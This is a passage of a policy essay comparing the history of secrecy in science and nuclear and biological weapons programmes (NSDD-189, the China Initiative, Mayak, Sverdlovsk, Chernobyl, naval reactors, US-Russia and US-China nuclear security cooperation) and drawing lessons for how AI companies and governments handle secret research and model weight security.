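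Under the directive, the government was to classify federally funded research at universities and laboratories if security required controlling it. Agencies had to decide whether to classify the work before awarding a grant, and review it periodically afterwards. They could restrict unclassified research only where a statute allowed it. This was simpler than the Corson panel's scheme because it largely replaced the grey area with a choice between open and classified work. That made it harder for officials to impose vague restrictions that a researcher might not discover until after doing the work.

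Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole that let the administration reassert control. The exception for statutes mattered because export controls are statutory.

### Too much classification

Reagan's rule works only if officials classify sparingly, and in 1997 a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported that they did not. According to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997), the commission found that federal secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret" and that leaks of classified information were "almost routine". It concluded that the government could protect its real secrets better if it had fewer of them.

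The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. A company can read an environmental rule and challenge it in court, but outsiders can't easily challenge the classification of a document they don't know exists.

The commission wanted Congress to set the rules by law. Under its proposal, secrets would expire after 10 years unless an agency recertified them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. To keep them secret beyond 30 years, an agency would have to show that releasing them would cause harm. Congress never passed such a law. Tom Blanton (2016), director of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations "never happened".

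Moynihan's findings are compatible with a policy of making research either open or classified. Many universities refuse classified work or confine it to separate sites, so an agency that classified too much academic research would lose good scientists. An AI company that wants defence contracts and already keeps its methods secret has less reason to refuse classified work.

### From guarding papers to suspecting people

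The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage. Unlike NSDD-189, which concerned information, the initiative often concerned scientists' connections. Many academics came under suspicion for failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs, even when nobody accused them of passing on secrets. The South China Morning Post reported that officials had investigated at least 150 scientists and charged about two dozen. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* notes that the prosecution of Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, was among those that failed.

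The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. According to Physics World, the department cited a perception that the programme unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal. Prosecutors could still pursue real thefts, and they indicted Linwei Ding two years later.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed scientists of Chinese descent working in the United States and received 1,304 replies. Seventy-two percent said they felt unsafe, and more than a third said they felt unwelcome. According to a summary by SCCEI, Stanford's centre on China's economy, 61 percent had considered leaving the country and 45 percent were avoiding federal grant applications. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China.

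These figures are worrying but can't show how much harm the initiative caused. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer the survey, and many who consider leaving never do. The pandemic and better jobs in China could also explain some departures.

Separate investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, provide a better comparison. In 2018 the NIH began asking universities about scientists' undisclosed foreign support. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had collaborated with scientists in China to 78,086 who had collaborated only with scientists in other foreign countries. They measured how the gap between the groups changed after the investigations began.

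Scientists with Chinese connections published 2.1 percent fewer papers in the main medical database than they otherwise would have, and citations to their papers there fell by 10.1 percent. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger for Asian scientists. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese partners.

The fall in citations may exaggerate the damage, since Chinese researchers could have stopped citing these scientists even if their research was no worse. The South China Morning Post described another study that found a sharp decline in how often Chinese researchers cited American work. But the same study estimated that anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 percent, and it found no fall in the average productivity of researchers in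 China. If these findings are right, the tensions hurt science in the United States more than in China, the country Washington was trying to hold back.

*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell in every field after 2018, but fell less in the fields that concern security officials most. The drop was 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and other fields with military uses, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as nursing and psychology. Wagner thinks scientists kept the partnerships they valued most and described their work in less sensitive language.

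Her draft doesn't estimate the effect of security policy. The decline occurred partly because China's purely domestic research grew faster than its joint work. She also counted co-authors from all foreign countries together, so her count would not change if a Chinese engineer replaced an American partner with a German one. Still, there is no sign in her results that suspicion reduced collaboration mainly where it was most dangerous.

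### From universities to AI companies

NSDD-189 gives frontier labs little protection because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work and industrial development. The directive was meant to stop the government from restricting research that scientists would otherwise publish. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training methods without any government order, so a rule against government restrictions would not have made them public.

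University research on AI safety can still qualify for the directive's protection. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025) applies the directive to the university's own researchers and warns that restrictions on publication can remove that protection. A university team that needs access to a company's unreleased model may therefore have to choose between better evidence and the freedom to publish. Labs could help by promising in advance to let researchers publish safety findings and to restrict only specific technical details.

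The Corson tests are more useful for AI than the directive's definition. A leading lab's newest training method could meet all four as long as competitors don't know the method. A method for detecting whether a model deceives its users would probably fail the third, because it would give a rival army little direct benefit. If Anthropic was right that a Chinese model could produce the same demonstration, the case for the Fable 5 restriction looks weak under the fourth test.

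The cryptography scheme would be hard to apply to AI research in general. Wallerstein notes that only a few dozen people worked in cryptography, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject well. Officials couldn't review every AI paper with the same care. Reviewing frontier models is more practical because only a handful of companies build them. The cryptographers also knew how the scheme worked and how to dispute an objection, whereas most AI developers cannot read the White House's review framework.

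Recent proposals would move AI further from Reagan's rule. Arnold's 2025 plan to make state secrets of the most dangerous models resembles the Atomic Energy Act, but it would cover far fewer projects than the act does in nuclear research. Gottheimer and Lawler's 2026 bill for compulsory NSA reviews would do to AI what Davida feared would happen to cryptography. The bill would cover models rather than research papers, so Congress could adopt it and still protect university research, but Congress would need to state clearly that scientists may publish what they learn about a model's dangers unless the government has classified that information.

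## Does secrecy make dangerous programmes less safe?

Publishing what scientists learn about a model's dangers could help a rival, so the case for publishing depends partly on whether secrecy makes dangerous work less safe. Weapons programmes provide the longest record, because governments have handled plutonium, germs and bombs in secret since the 1940s. Some programmes hid hazards from the people who ran the equipment or lived beside it, and people died, but others that were almost as secret were very safe.

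### How secrecy could raise or lower the risk

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. Suppose each competent reviewer has a 10 percent chance of noticing a flaw. Five reviewers would all miss it 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and fifty would all miss it about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Real reviewers share training and blind spots, so adding more helps less than these figures suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo's worry about a few dozen people judging an AI in secret rests on similar reasoning.

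Need-to-know rules can also stop operators from learning about a hazard, and they may then break a safety rule because nobody has told them what it is for. Managers can hide bad news more easily when journalists, courts and legislators can't see the files. Victims who don't know what harmed them can't sue, so the organisation has less reason to spend money on prevention. Staff at other plants with the same equipment may never hear about an accident.

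Most of the safety advantages of secret programmes don't depend on secrecy. These programmes often vet and train their staff carefully, punish sloppiness and control who can touch dangerous equipment. They may also have plenty of money and no competitor to beat to market. A government could provide all of this openly, except for some of the access control. Secrecy itself may make engineers more willing to admit errors, because the errors won't appear in a newspaper.

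### Accidents that officials hid from the victims

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Urals. Its cooling system had failed, and the liquid had dried into an explosive mixture of salts. The fallout drifted about 300 kilometres. A local newspaper said the glow in the sky was the northern lights. Mayak's closed city was not on any public map, so people named the disaster after Kyshtym, a nearby town.

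The authorities moved about a thousand people out of the nearest villages within a couple of weeks and roughly 10,000 more over the next two years, without telling them why. Many had already spent months eating food grown on contaminated land, and nobody knows how many people died.

Haste and poor equipment are enough to explain the explosion in the Urals. Secrecy did its clearest harm afterwards. Less than two weeks later, a British military reactor at Windscale caught fire. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, partly because he feared it would discourage the Americans from nuclear cooperation. But within days of the fire, officials publicly banned milk from nearby farms, while the villagers in the Urals never received such a warning.

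Secrecy also kept engineers in other countries from learning from the accident at Mayak. The CIA knew within a few years that a serious accident had happened there but didn't publish what it knew. When the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. The Soviet government confirmed it in 1989. The next year Congress ordered precautions against explosions at Hanford, where the United States had also stored waste that combined nitrates with organic chemicals.

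In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the epidemic from family interviews, gravestones, pathologists' notes and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation.

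Investigators mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from a military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city. Five men who lived and worked outside the strip had attended reserve classes at an army base inside it, starting on 2 April. That was the only day between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness when the wind blew along the strip. Livestock died in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away.

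Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. Health teams then gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but public warnings were about meat and sick animals. According to Meselson and colleagues' case table, at least 27 of the 66 people who died fell ill after 11 April. About 7,000 people lived in the neighbourhood under the cloud, few enough that doctors could have given them all antibiotics if they had known the cloud's path.

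Officials at the facility later said they knew of no escape. If that is true, they could not have warned anyone. But anyone who did know had a strong reason to keep quiet, since a warning would have pointed to a weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to have.

### What Chernobyl's operators didn't know

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 was an RBMK, a type whose power could rise when more of its cooling water turned to steam. The design had a second fault in its control rods, which each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. If an operator shut the reactor down when the rods were fully raised, the graphite first pushed water out of the lower core, which briefly increased the power there.

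In August 1986 a Soviet delegation told an international meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking rules, and advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency found this plausible. The advisers revised their view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, which concluded that several of the alleged violations were not against the rules and that earlier events had already revealed the reactor's faults.

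One was an accident at the Leningrad plant's first RBMK in November 1975, which released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. A Soviet commission that later re-examined the evidence found this explanation unconvincing, and said nobody had told those in charge of running RBMK plants the real causes. In 1976 experts recommended urgent work on the shutdown system, but nobody carried it out.

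After the Leningrad accident, officials added a rule that operators must shut the reactor down if the core held less than the equivalent of 15 control rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there understood the rule as a way to keep power evenly distributed. Dyatlov had an interest in defending himself, but the IAEA's advisers agreed that the operators didn't know how much the rule mattered for safety. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it. On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the crew went below the limit, probably without knowing the figure.

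Secrecy explains only part of this. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, mention that a Chernobyl engineer was training at Leningrad during the accident, although he didn't see it, so some news may have travelled informally. They also found that Soviet plants put electricity targets ahead of safety rules. When engineers discovered the control rod fault at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it. He promised changes but never made them, and many people assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

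Nikolai Steinberg, who led the later Soviet inquiry, told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's designers had refused to give him data from the accident. His team instead found records in a Supreme Court room that held radioactive evidence from the criminal case. He blamed the designers' arrogance on their ministry's "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition". But he thought the faults went unrepaired mainly for economic reasons. Moscow wanted nuclear power to free oil and gas for export, and Soviet factories could make RBMK parts more easily than the pressure vessels another reactor design needed. A stronger regulator with access to the designers' data might have forced the government to pay for repairs.

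### American plants and experiments

American officials also hid hazards, despite a free press and independent courts. At Rocky Flats, near Denver, workers made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. A fire there in September 1957 burned through filters meant to keep plutonium inside the building, and the public heard little about it. In 1969 plutonium caught fire again in a production area that still contained a lot of combustible shielding. Independent scientists then tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the plant, attributed most of it to drums of contaminated oil that had leaked for years. How much the plutonium harmed the neighbours' health remains disputed.

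The companies that ran the Rocky Flats plant had limited reason to fear lawsuits, because the government had agreed to cover their nuclear liabilities. Federal agents raided the plant in 1989, and its former operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Nearby landowners waited until 2016 for a $375 million settlement, and the companies could ask the government to reimburse them for it.

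Bad news could also fail to reach senior officials within the government. In 1988 congressional investigators revealed an internal memo listing 30 serious reactor incidents at the Savannah River weapons plant in South Carolina, some of them three decades old. Senior officials at the Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's plants, said they hadn't known. The operator, Du Pont, said it had told the department's local office.

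The clearest evidence about the motive for secrecy comes from medicine. In the 1940s doctors working for the bomb programme injected hospital patients with plutonium to see how the body retained it. According to *The AEC's Reaction*, part of the report by the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a medical official recommended declassifying one of the studies in December 1946. Two months later a reviewer at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) objected that declassification could lead to "a devastating lawsuit". In July 1947 directors at Argonne National Laboratory said releasing the reports wouldn't harm the national interest, but the AEC still refused.

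*Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) quotes a 1947 AEC memo telling officials to classify papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". That year the AEC also required new experiments to offer patients some hope of benefit and to have their written informed consent, and it would declassify older experiments only if they had met the same conditions. None of the 17 plutonium injections given before the new rules had met them, so these patient protections became a reason to keep the worst cases secret.

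The Atomic Energy Commission told few people about the rules. According to the American Institute of Physics, such guidelines often failed to reach the experimenters who needed them. Disclosing that American doctors had to ask permission would have given foreign spies nothing useful.

### Secret programmes with good records

The US Navy closely guards its ships' reactor designs. It has run more than 200 nuclear-powered ships since the 1950s and says that none has had a reactor accident or released radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Outsiders can't check every minor fault, but the navy would have struggled to hide a meltdown for decades from thousands of sailors and from foreign ports that test their own water.

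The sinking of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, with 129 people aboard, complicates this record. Investigators didn't blame a reactor accident, but the reactor probably shut down during the emergency, and the crew couldn't restart it in time to save the boat. The navy then developed a faster restart procedure and a strict system for certifying that submarines were safe to dive.

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme from 1949 to 1982. His office controlled design, training and maintenance, and he held posts in both the navy and the civilian atomic agency, so a fleet commander who wanted a ship at sea couldn't overrule him on reactor safety. Captains had to report problems directly to him. His successors serve eight-year terms, which outlast most officials who might press them to relax a standard. The programme also lets civilian nuclear regulators review new designs,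 and publishes annual figures on radiation exposure and harbour monitoring.

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 held up Rickover's programme as a model for NASA. The board praised its managers for seeking out dissenting opinions, and noted that the programme had taught more than 5,000 of its people the lessons of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. NASA ran the shuttle much more openly than the navy ran its reactors, yet lost two crews. Openness evidently doesn't guarantee safety, although the public inquiry into *Challenger* helped a secret programme learn from NASA's mistakes.

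The Soviet navy was just as secretive and had a much worse record. In 1961 the reactor cooling failed on the submarine K-19, which had no proper backup system, and eight men died of radiation within weeks. A refuelling accident near Vladivostok killed ten in 1985. Both navies hid their designs, so secrecy can't explain the difference in their records. Money, workmanship and Rickover's authority are more likely explanations.

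No nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident, although some came close. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming sequence. A government engineer concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. Later in the 1960s, aircraft carrying nuclear bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland, and conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

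Engineers improved the weapons in response. In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a nuclear explosion be below one in a billion over a new weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any accident. To meet this standard, designers surrounded the firing system with a barrier that blocks stray electricity. A "strong link" lets power through only after it receives a distinctive signal, while a "weak link" fails early in a fire so the bomb cannot detonate.

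But older weapons stayed in service. Bob Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s pressing the military to fix or retire them. The Pentagon did not take one type of missile off bombers on alert until 1990, after the danger had become public. That year three physicists with full access to the secret designs reviewed the arsenal for Congress and published an unclassified report. The engineers had found the problem and its solution in secret, but officials acted faster only under outside pressure.

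### Reviewers with clearances

In 1988, amid the revelations about Savannah River and other plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates its five members, who must be experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. They and their staff hold clearances and can inspect weapons plants, question workers and read classified records.

The board sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them and explain any rejection. It can't fine anyone or close a plant. Classified details stay secret, but the public can see what worries the board and how the department has responded. The department separately requires contractors to report mishaps to a central database, so local managers have less power to withhold them from headquarters.

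This arrangement depends on the board's access. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order limiting what the board could see and whom it could talk to, and Congress had to strengthen the board's legal rights the next year. But unlike Anthropic, which picks its own evaluators, the Energy Department can't replace a board member it dislikes.

Congress left naval reactors outside the authority of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, so one of the safest secret programmes largely oversees its own safety. That probably works because Rickover's office doesn't command the ships whose schedules it may disrupt. At Savannah River, by contrast, the Department of Energy had to both produce weapons material and judge whether production was safe.

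### What the record can't settle

Accidents in secret programmes are hard to count. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* recounts that in 1993 congressional auditors reported 13 secret, deliberate releases of radiation, but the agencies found far more when they searched their records. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that officials did not fully disclose 250 releases near Pueblo lands in New Mexico until 1994. The safety record of any secret programme may therefore look better than it was. There is also an opposite bias, because historians investigate secrecy at Chernobyl more closely than at a secret plant where nothing went wrong.

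Nobody has compared two similar plants that differed only in how secret they were. In the Soviet cases, secrecy also came with dictatorship. A Soviet engineer who defied an output target could lose his career, and he had no free newspaper or independent court to turn to. The American cases show that officials also hide hazards in a democracy, but none led to a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. That may be because democracy limited the damage or because the Americans had better equipment.

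Even so, it is possible to ask of each hidden fact whether a foreign enemy could have used it.

| Hidden fact | Kept from | Value to an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination around Mayak | Villagers and foreign engineers | Limited; American intelligence already knew of the plant |
| The anthrax release | Doctors and residents | High; it was evidence of a banned weapons programme |
| The causes of the Leningrad accident | Chernobyl's operators | Little |
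| The reactor incidents at Savannah River | The public and, reportedly, senior officials | Little |
| The plutonium injections | Patients' families and the public | None that Argonne's directors could see |

Only the anthrax release was clearly a valuable secret, and that was because the programme was illegal. In the other cases, officials could have told the people at risk without revealing how to build anything.

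The evidence therefore counts most heavily against hiding hazards from the people who operate, inspect or live near a dangerous facility, particularly when those who would be blamed decide what to hide. It gives much less reason to object to keeping designs from foreign spies. An AI company can keep its model's weights secret without creating the conditions that led to Chernobyl. It would come closer to those conditions if it told the engineers running a model to follow a safety rule but classified the test that showed why the rule was needed.

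## Can rivals help each other guard dangerous technology?

It can be worth explaining the reason for a safety rule to a rival as well as to one's own engineers. After 1991 the United States paid for fences, radiation detectors and better bookkeeping at Russian nuclear sites, and in 1998 American and Chinese scientists jointly equipped a vault near Beijing. Both were nuclear security projects, meant to protect nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. Unlike arms control, nuclear security doesn't require a country to give up any weapons.

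### Counting Russia's uranium

Soviet nuclear security had depended mainly on watching people. Scientists lived in closed cities, few could travel abroad, and people feared the KGB. When the Soviet Union collapsed, hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium remained in buildings with few detectors and unreliable records, and the staff often went unpaid. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a research plant near Moscow, carried home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. He took so little at a time that the losses looked like ordinary waste, and police caught him by chance.

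Late in 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. By the early 2010s the Nunn-Lugar programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles.

American and Russian weapons scientists also dealt with each other directly. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited its Russian counterpart in 1992. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he recommends starting with basic research, because it builds trust before anyone raises a sensitive subject. The American and Russian scientists began with joint physics experiments, and within a few years they were protecting nuclear material together.

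They began with ordinary obstacles such as steel doors, fences and cameras. At the exits, engineers installed monitors that could detect uranium or plutonium under someone's coat. Inside, staff measured the material, put tamper-evident seals on the containers and recorded everything on a computer. They could then check for theft with a simple sum:

Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

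If a store starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If the scales show 88.5, either the measurements are wrong or someone has taken 1.5 kilograms, the same amount Smirnov took.

An American engineer could put a detector beside a door without knowing the shape of the bomb parts behind it. At the most sensitive sites, Russians installed the equipment and Americans checked the work partly from photographs and videos. These arrangements took years to negotiate, and in 2001 American teams still could not enter about 100 of the roughly 250 buildings they wanted to help protect.

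The US Energy Department eventually completed security upgrades at more than 200 buildings in the former Soviet Union and more than 70 Russian warhead sites. These figures don't measure how many thefts the upgrades prevented, and security equipment works only if people use it. American auditors visiting one Russian facility around 2001 found the gate to a building that held nuclear material open and unguarded.

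The cooperation survived quarrels over Kosovo, Iraq and Georgia. But Russia, by then much richer, disliked being treated as a recipient of aid, and it let the main Nunn-Lugar agreement lapse in 2013. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress refused to pay for new projects in Russia. That December, Russian officials told the Americans that most joint security work at Russian sites would stop. The work ended mainly because of a wider political conflict, not because Russia caught American visitors stealing secrets.

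### A vault near Beijing

Hecker visited China in 1994 because he feared that its nuclear sites might be as vulnerable as Russia's. He didn't find the same turmoil, but security practices at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian centre near Beijing, were "lax or non-existent". He blamed years of isolation and a lack of expertise.

That July the State Department approved contacts between the three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Hecker had wanted to include basic science and, later, weapons safety, but most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about Chinese links to Pakistan's and North Korea's weapons programmes. Officials limited the exchange to arms control, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material, and a group from six government bodies oversaw it. The United States sent China no money, according to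 *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) by Nancy Prindle, who managed the China programmes at Sandia, one of the three laboratories.

The main project was a demonstration in June 1998. China supplied a vault-like room at the civilian institute, real nuclear material and instruments for measuring it. The Americans brought sensors, a computer that controlled entry and alarms, and software to account for the nuclear material. For a week, the two sides showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how the parts worked together.

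Each side could refuse a project that came too close to its secrets. When the Americans proposed a joint study of tremors from mining explosions to help monitor a nuclear test ban, a Chinese institute declined because the data might reveal how powerful China's past tests had been. Chinese scientists could also keep secrets from visitors. In October 1994, while Hecker's team was visiting China's main weapons laboratory, the laboratory set off a nuclear device at a distant test site without his knowledge.

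### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had details of seven American warheads, including the advanced W-88. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox had been set up to investigate the transfer of missile technology, and in 1998 it took up the warhead case as well. Its report, classified at first, concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American warheads. In March 1999 The New York Times ran a dramatic story about a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at the lab.

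Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker nonetheless calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah examined the damage for the director of central intelligence. It found that espionage had occurred and had probably sped up Chinese weapons development. But it thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American warheads. The panel also advised the government to study the value of scientific contacts rather than simply abandon them.

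The exchange's joint workshops began only in 1996, so they can't have been the source of what the informant brought in 1995. But Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s, and the dates don't rule out those earlier visits as the source. Hecker says nobody has proved the allegations about Los Alamos, but he has an interest in defending the laboratory he ran. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* also says that elaborate controls protected American secrets from the start, and that the exchange was only beginning to produce benefits.

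Officials and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off the American laboratories. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 also damaged relations, but China's conditions for resuming the exchange concerned the Cox Report, not the embassy. Around 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese warhead research, asked for a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency could persuade the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial".

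Qian insisted partly for personal reasons. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, told Hecker that many people in China had believed the Cox Report. Scientists whom the country had honoured for building its bombs found that even friends and relatives now thought the bombs were copied.

This is unusually direct evidence that alarm about spying can end useful security work. People on both sides said the exchange stopped because of the allegations, and the weapons laboratories never resumed it. Ending the exchange didn't isolate the Chinese laboratory. Hecker found from Russian publications that it had worked with Russia's weapons institutes since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons and very little on security.

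Critics of the exchange had a better argument than the unproven charges against Los Alamos: visitors can learn how a laboratory works without seeing a classified document. Hecker himself believes that China's scientists wanted this knowledge more than particular secrets, and that China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along American lines. But China's scientists learned most of it through universities and earlier visits, not from an exchange about locks and accounting.

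### What continued without the weapons laboratories

American laboratories returned to China in the 2000s, but worked mainly with civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they helped improve protection at 11 facilities holding large amounts of radioactive material, and workers removed thousands of other radioactive sources from 13 sites. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism was a foreign problem. It took several visits and workshops to change their minds, and a published manual might not have done so.

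In 2011 the two governments agreed to create a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, and it opened in March 2016. Hecker thinks that China's civilian specialists passed what they learned to the military sites. He admits that the Americans can't be sure how much those sites adopted, because the Americans lost direct contact with them after the Cox Report.

Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that Hui Zhang, an expert on China's nuclear policy, had called for the laboratory exchanges to resume with less sensitive work, but they haven't resumed. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says rivalry has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. In July, NTI helped bring American and Chinese experts together at the training centre for unofficial talks.

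### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It protects everyone, including the owner's enemies, from a rogue officer or a thief. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

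China asked for similar help in the early 1980s, when Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited its test site as a private citizen. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The officials' reason was doubtful, because the treaty's ban on helping others make nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, counts as an existing one. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia might have helped China with the locks.

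Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) compares American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China to find out when a country can share technology for guarding weapons. As Hatz summarises it, this depends on how complex the technology is and how far the two sides trust each other. A country with a simple lock can explain the principle and let the other country build its own. An advanced lock is part of the weapon's wiring, so engineers may have to discuss the weapon itself, and each side risks exposing something sensitive. The engineers will take that risk only if they have already worked together for a long time.

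Ding's argument helps explain why Hecker wanted to start with basic science in China. It also means governments can't simply wait for a crisis and then exchange their best safety technology, because the people who would have to explain it won't know each other.

Some people object that a reliable lock could make a government more willing to disperse its weapons or keep them ready to fire. The recipient may also distrust the lock. When the United States considered helping Pakistan with such locks after 2001, Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American equipment would contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. Sharing the principle behind a lock avoids that fear better than supplying the lock itself.

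### Common rules for private sites

Countries can also agree on security standards without revealing their own security arrangements to each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes recommendations on protecting nuclear material (INFCIRC/225), which sort material by how useful it would be for making a bomb. The top category includes two kilograms or more of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing at least five kilograms of uranium-235. The agency recommends that a site holding that much keep it in an inner area with few entrances, guard it around the clock and not let anyone work there alone.

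Each government also writes a description of the attackers its sites must withstand, such as a certain number of armed men with help from an employee. The description's existence is public, but its details are secret, as are floor plans and guard schedules. A country can invite foreign experts to review its security and keep their report confidential.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material makes part of this cooperation legally binding. It originally covered mainly international transport, but an amendment in force since 2016 extends it to domestic storage and use, and to sabotage. After a theft, a government must notify other countries that appear to be affected as soon as possible, but it need not reveal anything that would endanger its own security.

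These rules have large gaps. INFCIRC/225 is only advice, no inspector enforces the convention, and the convention doesn't cover military material, which makes up most of the material that could be used in a bomb. Still, the rules let governments compare security standards without revealing details that would help a thief.

### From uranium to model weights

RAND's five security levels, like INFCIRC/225, match protection to a type of attacker. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies tell their governments how they protect model weights, and that an international agency monitor and harmonise these national systems. Countries that didn't join couldn't import the most advanced AI chips. The Russians got money and equipment for improving their security, so it makes sense to look for a similar incentive, but Beijing would probably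 see the import ban as another American chip control.

Three nuclear practices look easiest to adapt:

| Practice | With nuclear material | With model weights | What sharing it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider rules | Nobody handles bomb material alone | Two people must approve any copying or transfer | Little; the idea is already public |
| Tamper evidence | Numbered seals on containers | Logs that staff can't secretly alter, and hardware that erases its keys if someone opens it | Little about the principle, a lot about a particular lab's system |
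| Notice of theft | The government warns other countries concerned | The lab tells its government, which warns others | That the defences failed, and perhaps what the stolen model can do |

Bucknall and colleagues assess technical cooperation for four risks. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by planting a back door in shared software. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, for example, makes it more useful as well as safer. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons can expose what a government knows about those weapons.

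Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and ways to verify what others are doing with AI are the most suitable areas for rivals to work together. They weighed the risks of cooperation but didn't try to measure its benefits, so their conclusion shows where cooperation would be least dangerous, which may not be where it would do the most good. Cooperation on verification has a precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to try out methods for checking a treaty.

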